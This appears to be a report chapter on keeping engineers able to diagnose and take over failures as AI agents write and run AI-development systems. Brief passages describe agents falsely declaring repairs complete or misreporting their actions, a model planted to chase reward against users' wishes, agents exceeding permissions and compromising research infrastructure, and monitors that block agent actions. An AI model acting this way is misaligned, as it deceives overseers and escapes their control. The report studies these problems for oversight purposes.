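Software engineers can practise on a live system because they can often undo the damage. They use three main kinds of exercise.

In a rehearsal, a newcomer diagnoses a past outage. Google's reliability handbook calls its version the "Wheel of Misfortune". A colleague describes the first alert, the newcomer says what they would check, and the colleague tells them what they would see. This takes little effort and lets the newcomer practice choosing what to check next. But the colleague can answer only from what people already know about the outage.

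In a planned failure exercise, engineers switch off part of a service, such as a database, and respond as they would to a real outage. They agree beforehand when to stop and how to restore the service. Fault injection uses software to cause such failures, sometimes at random. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, for example, shuts down servers during working hours, when engineers are available to help.

Live exercises partly avoid Bainbridge's problem. The organisers choose the fault but need not predict all its effects, because the real system contains connections that nobody has put into a simulator. In the Logstash case, engineers did not realise that a slow logging program could stall their main server. If they had deliberately slowed the program on a quiet afternoon, they might have discovered this without a deadline. They would have needed a reliable way to stop the exercise, since a hidden connection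 could also harm users.

Fault injection may give people very little practice if it makes the software more robust. When a server shuts down and the system replaces it automatically, nobody has to diagnose anything. To keep people in practice, some exercises have to defeat the automatic recovery or require engineers to explain what it did.

The evidence for these exercises comes largely from practitioners' reports. Exercises clearly help when they expose a weakness that engineers can then repair, but it is harder to know whether they make participants better at diagnosis. A company could test this by randomly assigning newcomers either to rehearse past outages or only to read about them, then giving both groups an unfamiliar fault to diagnose several months later.

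### Practice for people who supervise AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who supervise AI agents regularly do the underlying work without AI, or rotate between assisted and unassisted work. They base this on research into other kinds of automation and have not tested it on supervisors of agents.

What people do during unaided work probably matters more than how many hours they spend on it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had AI find their errors learned little, while those who fixed errors themselves did much better. A researcher who spends a day typing routine code may therefore gain less than one who spends an hour finding out why a program fails. People can also practice on faults in real work. If agents normally handle every interruption to a training run, engineers could diagnose one a week themselves and compare their explanation with the agent's,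 using copied logs when the real run can't be delayed.

Predicting results takes less time. Before an agent runs an experiment, the researcher writes down what should happen to the loss and why. If the result is different, the researcher has misunderstood something or the experiment has a fault. This resembles the freezes in the spacecraft training, which seemed to help with novel faults. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest that supervisors record their own view before seeing an agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't influence them. A supervisor could predict the results of two or three experiments chosen at random from the hundreds an agent may run in a day.

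Rebuilding a component by hand teaches people why its parts are there. A researcher could write a small program that loads text, computes the loss and combines the results from several processors. They would have to decide how much each token should count, and might then recognise the fault in the short-message example. Rebuilding takes longer than prediction, and the knowledge goes out of date when agents change the real program, so it makes most sense for components whose faults are hard to see or can do lasting damage.

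Diagnosing planted faults is the practice closest to a real takeover. A trainer could shuffle the text badly or give some tokens too much weight in a small training run, then ask a researcher to explain the loss curve. At $2 an hour for each processor, a two-hour run on eight processors costs $32. The trainer should sometimes plant no fault, because real supervisors must also recognise when nothing is wrong.

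A computer could make these exercises less predictable by choosing two faults at random. Thirty possible faults make 435 pairs, so the trainer could not have rehearsed them all. In some pairs, the faults would hide each other's symptoms, as can happen in real failures. But somebody would still have thought of each individual fault beforehand. A small training run also cannot reproduce every problem of a large one, such as the loss spikes in Marin's larger model.

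Employers could also plant errors in an agent's ordinary work to see whether supervisors notice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training. Scores based on a few planted errors are imprecise. If a supervisor catches eight of ten, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring can become workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without supervising better.

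Bainbridge also objected that operators will stop trusting a computer if artificial failures make it seem less reliable than it is. Supervisors should therefore know that some errors are planted, and learn which ones soon afterwards. Someone also has to remove every planted error before the work is used.

### What practice costs

Bainbridge pointed out that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training, because their operators don't get the practice that a less reliable system would give them on the job.

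Suppose an AI laboratory gives 20 people four hours of practice every two weeks, at a cost of $500,000 a year including equipment. The practice takes 20 × 4 × 26 = 2,080 hours a year, or about one full-time job. Whether it is worth the money depends on how often people have to take over and how much the practice helps.

If a serious failure requires a takeover once every five years, and practice raises the chance of success from 50% to 70%, the programme prevents an average of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 disasters a year. At $500,000 a year, it pays for itself if a disaster costs more than $500,000 / 0.04 = $12.5 million. Preventing a loss like Knight Capital's would easily justify it, but saving a few days of a training run might not. If serious failures came only once every 50 years, a disaster would have to cost $125 million for the programme to break even, even though people would have even less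 real experience to rely on.

The 20-point improvement is the most uncertain figure. The refresher and pilot experiments did not measure what happens when an unforeseen failure occurs years later. An employer can at least test people on unfamiliar combinations of faults several months after training, and compare the cost of more practice with the cost of an automatic stop or another way to give them more time.

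Practice also takes time from other work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that discourage careful supervision, such as those that reward maximum output. A researcher under such a target will find it hard to spend an afternoon diagnosing a fault that an agent could fix in minutes.

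## Using AI to diagnose failures in systems built by AI

An employer could have an AI agent diagnose failures instead of keeping people in practice. Agents already diagnose many software faults in minutes. If they could do the same with novel failures, the operator would only have to decide whether to believe the diagnosis. How hard that decision is depends on how often agents are wrong and whether a person can tell when they are.

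### How an AI investigator works

An AI investigator is a language model with tools for reading a failing system's records and running commands. It typically works in four steps and can go wrong at each:

1. It gathers evidence, such as logs, measurements, source code and recent changes. It may overlook the part that matters, because a large system produces far more records than a model can read at once.
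2. It proposes causes. It may mistake a symptom for the cause, or never think of the true cause.
3. It tests them by searching the records or running experiments. It may look only for evidence that supports its first idea, and an experiment on a live system may do harm.
4. It reports a cause or applies a fix. The report may sound more certain than the evidence allows, and the fix may be incomplete or break something else.

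AI agents often struggle with the first two steps. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, worked with failures for which half an hour of records came to about 2 GB. One widely tested agent often skipped some of the files and settled on the first unusual reading it found. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, describe an agent that investigated a sudden delay in a telecom system. It concluded that network errors on one machine were the cause because their count had jumped the most, but that count was always erratic under heavy load. The real cause was an overloaded processor elsewhere, whose readings had changed much less.

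In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed several agents, all using the same language model, as they investigated a single fault in an online shop. The shop's cart program checks stock by sending requests to its inventory program. A bad setting stopped these requests from reaching any running copy of the inventory program. The cart program reported many errors, but the inventory program reported none because it was receiving no requests.

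One agent could search the records freely. It found that the cart was failing, and it found 1,291 log messages about refused connections to the inventory program. It then checked that program's requests, which had fallen from about 1,450 a minute to zero, and correctly identified the inventory program as the cause. A second agent followed a prewritten procedure that had no step for reading logs, and it wrongly identified the cart. A third moved from program to program, examining only the calls each one received. It also stopped at the cart, because the inventory program was receiving no calls to examine.

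In Reason's terms, the second and third agents misapplied a rule that may work well for other faults. Across 90 faults and three mid-priced models, the agents that chose their own steps averaged 65% to 77% correct, while those with partly fixed procedures averaged 16% to 53%. Bi and colleagues point out that this does not prove the procedures caused the difference. To show that, they would have to remove the fixed steps from one agent and change nothing else.

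### What counts as a correct diagnosis

Researchers measure these agents on benchmarks, which are collections of failures with known causes. Early scores were low. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best model at first solved about 11% of the 335 failures in OpenRCA. Jha reported in *ITBench* that agents resolved 11.4% of the scenarios about keeping software services running.

Agents have improved quickly since then. The best score on Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), a newer version of part of that benchmark, was 47% at its launch in May, and Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* lists higher scores. Bi and colleagues assembled another new benchmark, RCAtlas, from eight older collections. In a third, Fu, Drabla and colleagues' *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents must also repair the system. The scores are hard to compare because each benchmark defines success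 differently.

| Benchmark | What the agent must do | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | Get every requested item right, which can include the faulty component, the reason, and the starting time to within 60 seconds | 46% for a general-purpose agent (Huang and colleagues) |
| ITBench-AA | Name every true cause and as few false ones as possible | 56.2% (Artificial Analysis) |
| RCAtlas | Name a truly faulty component first | 88.9% (Bi and colleagues) |
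| Incident-Arena | Repair a running system so that it stays repaired, without making forbidden changes | 64.3% (Fu and colleagues) |

On ITBench-AA, an agent that misses any true cause of a failure scores zero for that failure. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are right, so naming the one true cause and one component that wasn't a cause earns 50%. This penalises agents that report everything suspicious. At launch, one model averaged 83 steps per failure and scored 30%, while another averaged 31 steps and scored 46%. Models that investigated for longer tended to report side effects as causes.

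RCAtlas is less demanding because the agent doesn't have to explain what went wrong with the component. Bi and colleagues also excluded failures with several faults and failures for which neither a model nor an automatic check could find evidence in the records. These exclusions make the test fairer, but multiple faults and missing evidence are two of the things that make novel failures hard to diagnose. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) warns that oversimplified benchmarks may overstate how well diagnostic methods work. A benchmark, like Bainbridge's simulators, can contain only faults that somebody already knows about.

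Agents also do better when they know the particular system. Gopal and Krishnan gave an agent the same evidence with and without a set of rules about which readings indicate which fault. They derived the rules from failures in one copy of an online system and tested them on another. With the rules, the agent's score rose from 14.1% to 35.9%. A general five-step procedure for reasoning about the evidence did not help. Without the rules, the agent solved 11 cases when it followed the procedure and 22 when it didn't, though that difference could be due to chance.

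This fits premise 2, that diagnosis requires knowledge of the system, and suggests that the premise applies to machines as well as people. But the helpful rules linked symptoms to known types of fault, so the experiment provides little evidence about new types.

### Lucky answers and hit-and-miss tools

An agent can name the right cause without good evidence for it. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study of a newer version of OpenRCA in which a large share of the correct answers lacked such evidence. It also cites research on coding agents in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the runs that passed their tests, depending on the model, reached the repair through a chaotic or unverified process. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) therefore grades the completeness of an agent's evidence and the order of causes as well as the final answer. Fu and colleagues report 76% accuracy on this benchmark, but only 38% on a measure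 of whether the evidence was complete.

An AI tool's lucky guess can end an outage, but a wrong guess may look the same, so the operator cannot judge which to trust. Hochstein, writing on Surfing Complexity in 2026, called the available tools "hit-and-miss". They sometimes find the problem and are sometimes far off, and their output gives little indication of how much to trust it. Hochstein regards an AI diagnosis as one more uncertain signal for engineers to combine with the rest.

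A tool that marks its doubtful diagnoses can be more useful than its accuracy suggests. Suppose 20 of a tool's 100 diagnoses are wrong. If it marks none as doubtful, an engineer has to check all 100 to find the errors. If it marks 30 as doubtful and these include 18 of the errors, an engineer who checks only those 30 will miss two errors.

Running the agent several times can help find doubtful answers. Bi and colleagues ran a weaker model three times on each failure, and in about a third of cases it was right in some runs and wrong in others. With a stronger model, this happened in only 7% to 8% of cases. Disagreement between runs is a good reason to investigate, but agreement is less reassuring, because a model can make the same mistake every time. The weaker model's multi-step agents did not solve 14% to 16% of the cases in any of the three runs.

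The agent's reasoning may also contain warning signs. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and listed 16 common reasoning failures, some of which predict whether the final answer is correct. An engineer with time to read the reasoning could watch for these.

### From diagnosis to repair

Agents that find the fault often fail to repair it. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which agents chose an invalid recovery action for 39.5% to 62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. In their own benchmark, agents made 3,000 attempts at 20 repairs, with an hour for each. They usually took their first correct action within about three minutes. In 1,638 attempts they took every action in the reference solution, but 672 of those attempts still failed.

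These agents were weakest at the last step of a takeover, checking the result. About half of those 672 failed only because the service had not recovered when the agent declared the job finished. A queue of work might still have been draining, or duplicate records created by the fault might have remained. Most of the others broke a safety condition, for example by changing a setting again after it was already right. When an agent fixed only some of a system's faults, it nearly always reported success anyway.

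Few of these benchmarks include people for comparison. In one set of database faults that Fu and colleagues cite, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. Agents are improving so fast that this gap may not last.

### Tests on an AI company's own systems

Anthropic now has a Claude model review every proposed change to its code. In 2026 the company examined the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that this review would have caught roughly a third of them before release. That is valuable because people had missed all of these bugs, but the rest would still have reached users. Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the review would have raised.

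Agents have also helped with live failures. After a routine upgrade, tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs began to crash. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the machines. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken. The method suits an agent because each test is simple and there are many to do.

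Anthropic also examined 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, for example while working out why a training run kept crashing. It asked several models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, then decided whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 suggested the better step 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, these figures show that the models are improving but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

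Anthropic built auditing agents to find flaws in what a model has learned, which code review cannot detect. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes tests of these agents on models in which researchers had planted flaws. One model had learned to do whatever it believed its reward would favour, even when users would not want it. An investigator agent that could question this model, analyse data and examine the model's internal workings found the underlying flaw in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. Newer models would probably do better. But the researchers could check the agents' answers against the flaws they had planted, which nobody can do for a flaw that arises by accident.

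### Automated diagnosis with pilots in charge

NASA had earlier tested how people use an automated diagnosis. In *Evaluating Fault Management Operations Concepts for Next-Generation Spacecraft* (Hayashi, Ravinder and colleagues, 2009), eight pilots handled electrical faults during simulated spacecraft launches while also watching the flight display for colour changes. Each pilot flew seven launches with each of two aids, Elsie and Besi. With Elsie, pilots had to work out the original fault from a cascade of alarms and then find the right checklist in a menu. Besi included a program that used a model of the electrical system to identify the likely cause, which the pilot could select to open the matching checklist.

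Besi's diagnosis saved about 19 seconds, and the link to the checklist, which needed far less software, saved another 20. Pilots failed to handle the faults properly in 7 of 56 launches with Besi and 15 of 56 with Elsie. All of that difference came from launches with two faults, where they failed in 4 of 24 with Besi and 12 of 24 with Elsie. With one fault, they failed in 3 of 32 with either aid. While working on faults, they missed 3 colour changes with Besi and 30 with Elsie. The automated diagnosis therefore seems to have helped most when the pilots were busiest, although Besi's clearer graphics may explain part of the benefit.

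In eight of the launches with Besi, a faulty sensor led the program to name a cause that did not exist. The researchers had altered the program to see how pilots would respond to a false diagnosis. The pilots failed only one of these launches, compared with four of eight launches with Elsie that had the same faults. Besi's checklists often had the pilot compare the diagnosis with a reading, which may have prevented more failures.

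Eight launches are too few to show that people generally catch false diagnoses. The pilots had also just completed about 12 hours of training on the system and passed an exam. Someone who had accepted correct diagnoses for five years might not look at the reading as carefully.

### Reasons to delegate and reasons not to

Speed is the most obvious advantage of an AI investigator. On RCAtlas, the most accurate agent took less than five minutes and cost about 26 cents per failure, and another took 45 seconds and was right 85.6% of the time. When a failure is causing more harm every minute, a fairly reliable guess may be more useful than a certain answer an hour later.

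Agents can also search more widely than a person. In the online shop, one agent wrote a program that compared every measurement of every component before and during the fault. A company can run many agents at once, each following a different idea, whereas its engineers may know only a few parts of the system well.

An agent's explanation may also help people rebuild their own understanding. An engineer who hasn't looked at a program for months could ask the agent to trace how the fault spread and show the reading that supports each step. Explanations seemed to help the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, but a useful next test would be whether engineers also learn from them during an outage, when they are rushing to end it.

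A serious argument against delegating diagnosis to an AI is that it may have the same blind spots as the agent that built the system, in which case its opinion adds little. For example, a model that, when writing a program, wrongly assumed every processor would have the same number of tokens might assume so again when reviewing it. Anthropic's retrospective does not establish how common this is, because Anthropic mainly tested Claude on code that engineers had written. Using a model from another developer may help, but models trained on similar text could still share some mistakes.

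A false cause can also be convincing. The agent that blamed network errors in the telecom system based its diagnosis on a real and dramatic reading. People make such mistakes too. Huang and colleagues describe an engineer at a cloud company who saw the number of active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 during an outage and blamed the database. But an agent can write a fluent explanation for any cause it names, so fluency is little evidence that the diagnosis is correct. Agents have also sometimes misreported their own actions, so an operator should confirm from separate records that a test or repair took place.

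People also lose practice at the work they delegate, as Bainbridge warned about automatic control. When an AI agent diagnoses failures, people lose practice at diagnosis too, the task that designers had left to them.

### Whether checking is easier than finding

Delegating diagnosis to AI would matter less for the operator's knowledge if checking a diagnosis were much easier than finding it. Some problems are like this. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

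Almost anyone can check whether a log contains the message an agent quotes, but the agent's diagnosis is harder to confirm because several causes can produce the same symptoms. A person has to know how the system's parts affect each other to judge whether the proposed cause would produce the symptoms. To rule out other causes, they also need to know what else could produce those symptoms, which may take nearly as much knowledge as finding the cause themselves.

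An experiment can replace some of that knowledge. The person predicts what a change to the system should do if the diagnosis is right, writes the prediction down, and then makes the change.

Suppose a company's AI service has become slow. To save time, the service stores the work it has done on the beginning of each prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins the same way. A request takes one second if the service can reuse stored work and three seconds if it can't. Last week it could do so for 80% of requests, so the average time was

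0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 seconds.

Now it can do so for only 50%, and the average is 2.0 seconds. An AI investigator reports that the store is too small, so the service deletes work before it can reuse it.

The explanation fits the readings. If it is right, a larger store should bring reuse back up, so the engineer makes the store ten times larger on one server. After several hours, reuse on that server is still 50%. The engineer can now reject the explanation without knowing the real cause.

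The investigator then finds that another agent recently changed an app that sends three eighths of the requests. The app now puts the exact time at the beginning of every prompt, so no two of its prompts begin the same way. This should have reduced reuse to 5/8 × 80% = 50%, as observed. The engineer predicts that moving the time to the end of the prompts will bring reuse back to 80% and the average to 1.4 seconds, and tries this on one server. That server improves as predicted while the unchanged servers do not, which is good evidence that moving the time caused the improvement and that the service did not recover by itself.

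A less specific prediction can mislead people, because a fix may work for the wrong reason. Suppose a different program, also written by an agent, fails to release 1 GB of memory every hour. It becomes slow two days after it starts, when it has used up the 48 GB it had to spare. The investigator wrongly blames a new feature that compresses data. Engineers remove the feature and restart the program, and it is fast again, but only because the restart freed the memory. They close the case that afternoon, and the program is slow again two days later.

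They had predicted that the program would speed up, but it would have done so under either explanation. They could have restarted one slow server with the compression still on. If that server also became fast, the restart alone would explain the recovery. Or they could have watched the memory for a few hours after the repair and seen it climb by 1 GB an hour. To think of either test, they would have had to realise that their repair made two changes, and know what a restart does to a program's memory.

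The engineer who blamed the database got a clearer answer, because repairing the database did not end the outage. Further investigation showed that processor use in one part of the system had risen from 1.6% to 98%. Restarting that part restored every service, which is good evidence that the trouble was there but does not explain why the processor became overloaded.

These tests work only when people can change the system safely and have time to see the result. An engineer can try a larger store on one server, but a reactor crew cannot turn off the cooling to test a diagnosis. Operators who cannot run such a test have to judge the diagnosis from the evidence already available, which requires more knowledge of the system.

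## How much understanding AI developers need to keep

AI developers now have fewer chances to learn how their systems work by building them. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer there now merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. But there is still more code to read for anyone who wants to understand it. If careful reading took an engineer one hour a day in 2024, reading eight times as much at the same pace would take eight hours.

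Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's research and development, not only its coding, AI performs. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, although none of it was fully autonomous. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records. Claude studied how people and AI had done them, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation, so the estimate relies on Claude's judgement of its own role. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the estimate also leaves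 out how well the supervising person understood the result.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. People still set the priorities and judged the results. They also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This gives researchers some practice, but they can often see that an agent's output looks wrong and correct it without understanding the code.

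Some researchers say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, says that staff have to ask one copy of a model to read what another has produced. An Anthropic employee describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", which is the point when people have to take over from the automation. It isn't clear from a few remarks how common this is.

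Researchers also ask each other for help less often. Attendance at OpenAI teams' sessions for troubleshooting experiments fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Asking less often saves time if agents solve the problems, but an Anthropic employee recalls that small favours between colleagues used to create "a little mutual awareness". When a large failure involves several teams, engineers need to know what their colleagues know.

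The systems are changing faster too. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credits AI with 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

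### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone responsible for an AI's work must keep a minimum understanding of it, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Below it, a person can still approve the AI's work but can't meaningfully oversee it. The person needs three abilities:

- to verify an answer by looking for contradictions and unsupported steps, instead of accepting it because it sounds right;
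- to reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, without a summary from the AI;
- to recognise when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stop or call for help.

Being good at one of these cannot make up for lacking another.

Under this standard, a programmer must know what a program assumes, what has to stay true while it runs, and how it can fail. The programmer may forget the language's exact syntax, because the standard does not require people to do the work by hand. Lin and colleagues suggest testing programmers without AI, for example by planting a bug and asking them to diagnose it. They regard a team as below the threshold if its only way to debug a program is to hand the problem back to an AI.

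They also claim that oversight often collapses suddenly at the threshold, but they report no experiment showing this and do not say what test score would mark the threshold. Ability could fall steeply without one. Suppose a diagnosis requires connecting five facts, and an engineer has the same independent chance *q* of knowing each. The engineer's chance of completing the diagnosis is *q*⁵, which is 59% when *q* is 0.9, 17% when it is 0.7 and 3% when it is 0.5. Success on a routine task that requires only one of those facts would fall much less, so a manager who watched routine work could miss the problem.

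If people cannot reach the minimum, Lin and colleagues want the organisation to redesign the work, narrow the person's role or move the responsibility to someone who can exercise it. This would protect people from blame for systems they cannot control, which was Elish's concern. But it wouldn't help in a takeover unless somebody else knew enough to step in.

### Comprehension audits

AI companies' warning thresholds mostly concern what their models can do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for instance, METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Bodkin and colleagues found no published scheme that makes staff's understanding a condition for continuing development, so they propose one.

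In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a contribution, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. They study it without telling the team responsible, then call that team to a meeting at short notice. The team has to explain what it built, why, and how it can fail. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to answer questions. They can divide the questions among themselves, as long as someone can answer each important one.

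The required depth depends on the subject:

| Tier | Subjects | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the software, and how the work was done | Thorough answers, including the reasons for important choices |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | Good knowledge and appropriate care |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field in general understands |

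A team passes if its understanding is acceptable on every subject the auditors examine. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline, if it has a gap in a less critical part. It fails if it has a significant gap in an important part, and the company must then pause the contribution and any release that depends on it until the team shows it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. The results do not count in anyone's performance review, which gives people less reason to hide what they don't know.

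Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grades with two fictional cases. In one, a team has built software that scores experiments and automatically promotes the best model. The team's leader explains the design well but wrongly says that the software ignores runs that stop early. It fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so it could promote a model from an unfinished run. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

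In the other case, an engineer sees a test score swing by six points, repeats the test on another machine and reports the second result. The engineer can name three possible causes but doesn't know which is right, and admits having no good reason to discard the first result. The team still passes because the engineer understands what was done and what remains unexplained. The auditors only give advice about the poor analysis.

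### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a sample of the work. Suppose a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail, and auditors choose *n* of them at random. If the results are independent, the probability that all *n* pass is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The probability *p* of finding at least one failure is therefore

*p* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*), rounded up.

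If a quarter of contributions would fail, the auditors need 17 audits for a 99% chance of finding a failure (*n* = ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) = 16.01, rounded up). Bodkin and colleagues give the same figure. If only 5% would fail, the auditors need 90 audits.

Seventeen audits a quarter would probably reveal a widespread loss of understanding, which Bodkin and colleagues designed the method to detect, but they could miss a rarer problem. At a failure rate of 5%, 17 audits have only a 58% chance of finding a failure, and even if all 17 teams pass, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 16%. The formula also works only if auditors recognise every failure. If they miss half, they need 35 audits to reach the same 99%. They can improve their chances by also choosing work that looks risky, but then the share that fails no longer estimates the company-wide rate.

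### Falling human review

A decline in how closely people review code may be a warning sign. Bodkin and colleagues measured this in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI development. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with October 2025 to June 2026. By the last quarter, about 17% of proposed changes showed traces of AI use. The true share is probably higher, because many tools leave no trace.

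| Type of change | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | None found | 71% | None found | 1.4 |
| From high-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

People still review most ordinary changes, but they leave only about half as many comments per line, partly because the changes have become longer. Among reviewed changes with no detected AI use, the average length rose from about 370 lines in March 2024 to 600 in June 2026, while the average number of comments per change fell from 1.4 to 1.1.

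The high-volume accounts are the 42 that merged at least 300 changes in one quarter. The researchers did not check whether AI wrote those changes. In repositories that were active throughout the study, people reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, so a change in the mix of projects seems to explain much of the fall to 20%.

Comments are also an imperfect sign of understanding. The line counts include automatically generated files that nobody needs to read. A reviewer may say little because the code is good, or comment on spelling and miss a serious fault. In the fictional case that ended in failure, a reviewer had approved every change. Public projects may also differ from the private work of leading laboratories. Bodkin and colleagues accept that neither stable nor falling figures prove whether people understand the code. They would use the figures to help auditors decide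 where to look.

### Passing an audit and taking over

An audit would probably expose the misunderstanding behind many software faults. In the short-message example, an auditor could ask why the program gives ten processors equal weight. A team that understood the program would answer that it assumes each processor has the same number of tokens, and the auditor could then ask what happens when the numbers differ.

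Passing the audit is poor evidence that a team can diagnose a failure in what a model has learned, because the audit does not require anyone to explain the root causes of model behaviour. That exemption is reasonable, since nobody has the knowledge that a stricter standard would require. The researchers who updated GPT-4o might have been able to meet the standard by describing each reward and how they combined them, but they would still not have known where in the model's parameters the flattery came from.

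Even for ordinary software, people who can explain a system may be unable to find a new fault in it, as in the PLANT experiment. In an audit, a team discusses work it has already done, while nothing is failing. Finding planted bugs, which Lin and colleagues recommend, is closer to a takeover, and auditors could end each meeting by having the team look for one.

Audits of single contributions can also miss faults in how the contributions interact. Woods' theorem says that any one person's model of a system becomes less accurate as the system grows, and this applies to teams too. At Bluesky, the new service and the server it called could each have made sense to the people who built them. Auditors who questioned both groups together might have asked how many connections one request could open.

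Finally, an audit checks what people understood when they approved the work, and they may have forgotten this by the time the work fails. Bodkin and colleagues would partly address this by giving the people who take over from a departing expert on an important system about two months to show that they understand it. But someone who stays and never looks at the code again would face no deadline unless auditors returned to that code.

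### What each kind of failure requires

What people need to know to take over depends on whether they have to stop the harm, reverse it, diagnose its cause or redesign the system. Nobody has measured these requirements for AI development. Those in the table are inferred from the training and serving failures described earlier, with the added case of agents that exceed their permissions.

| Failure | To stop it | To reverse it | To diagnose it | To redesign the system | Who must know |
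|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware stops | How to pause the run | Where the last checkpoint is | How to test each machine | How the machines depend on each other | One engineer with a procedure; a team to redesign |
| Hardware miscalculates | Which results are suspect | When the errors began | How much healthy machines' results differ | Which calculations to repeat as a check | A hardware specialist and a training specialist |
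| Loss spikes | What loss is normal | Which checkpoint came before the trouble | How data, optimizer and model design interact | What each safeguard limits | One person to stop and reverse; a team for the rest |
| Data fault | Which change in loss or output is abnormal | When the bad data entered the run | How the software selects, orders and weights text | What each source of text is for | People who know the data and people who know the training software |
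| Flawed reward | Which behaviour is unwanted | Which earlier model lacked it | What each reward favours and how they combine | What a good answer is, and who should judge it | A team, with testers from outside it |
| Serving fault | Which servers or versions to withdraw | Which earlier version is sound | How routing, token selection and the compiler affect answers | How to test answers on the live service | One person to withdraw it; several specialists to diagnose it |
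| Agent exceeds its permissions | How to cut off its access | What it changed, and which changes are permanent | What it could reach, and which records it could not alter | Which permissions the task needs | One person with authority to stop it; a security and research team for the rest |

Stopping a failure usually takes the least knowledge, and one person on duty should be able to do it without waiting for a team. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, and later restored it with additional restrictions. People could shut the service down without knowing why the agents had behaved that way, but they had to know what the agents could reach to choose the restrictions.

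The effects of a flawed reward can be especially hard to reverse. If every saved version of the model has learned the unwanted behaviour, none is safe to restore, and the company has to retrain the model before anyone fully understands the fault.

### The case for keeping less

Some researchers want to automate AI research completely, without people inspecting the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite one such research programme and a company called Recursive. The people behind both acknowledge that making this safe is an unsolved problem.

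Supporters of automated review can argue that agents now do too much work for people to read it all. In August 2026, Anthropic's live monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further checks, and only the 50 or so most urgent went to people. Human review is also a weak standard, since people had approved the bugs that Anthropic's AI reviewer later caught.

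A computer can sometimes verify a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, which gives better assurance than a careful reader can. But the specification may be wrong. In the short-message example, a proof could show that the program correctly averages ten numbers, even though the numbers should not have equal weight.

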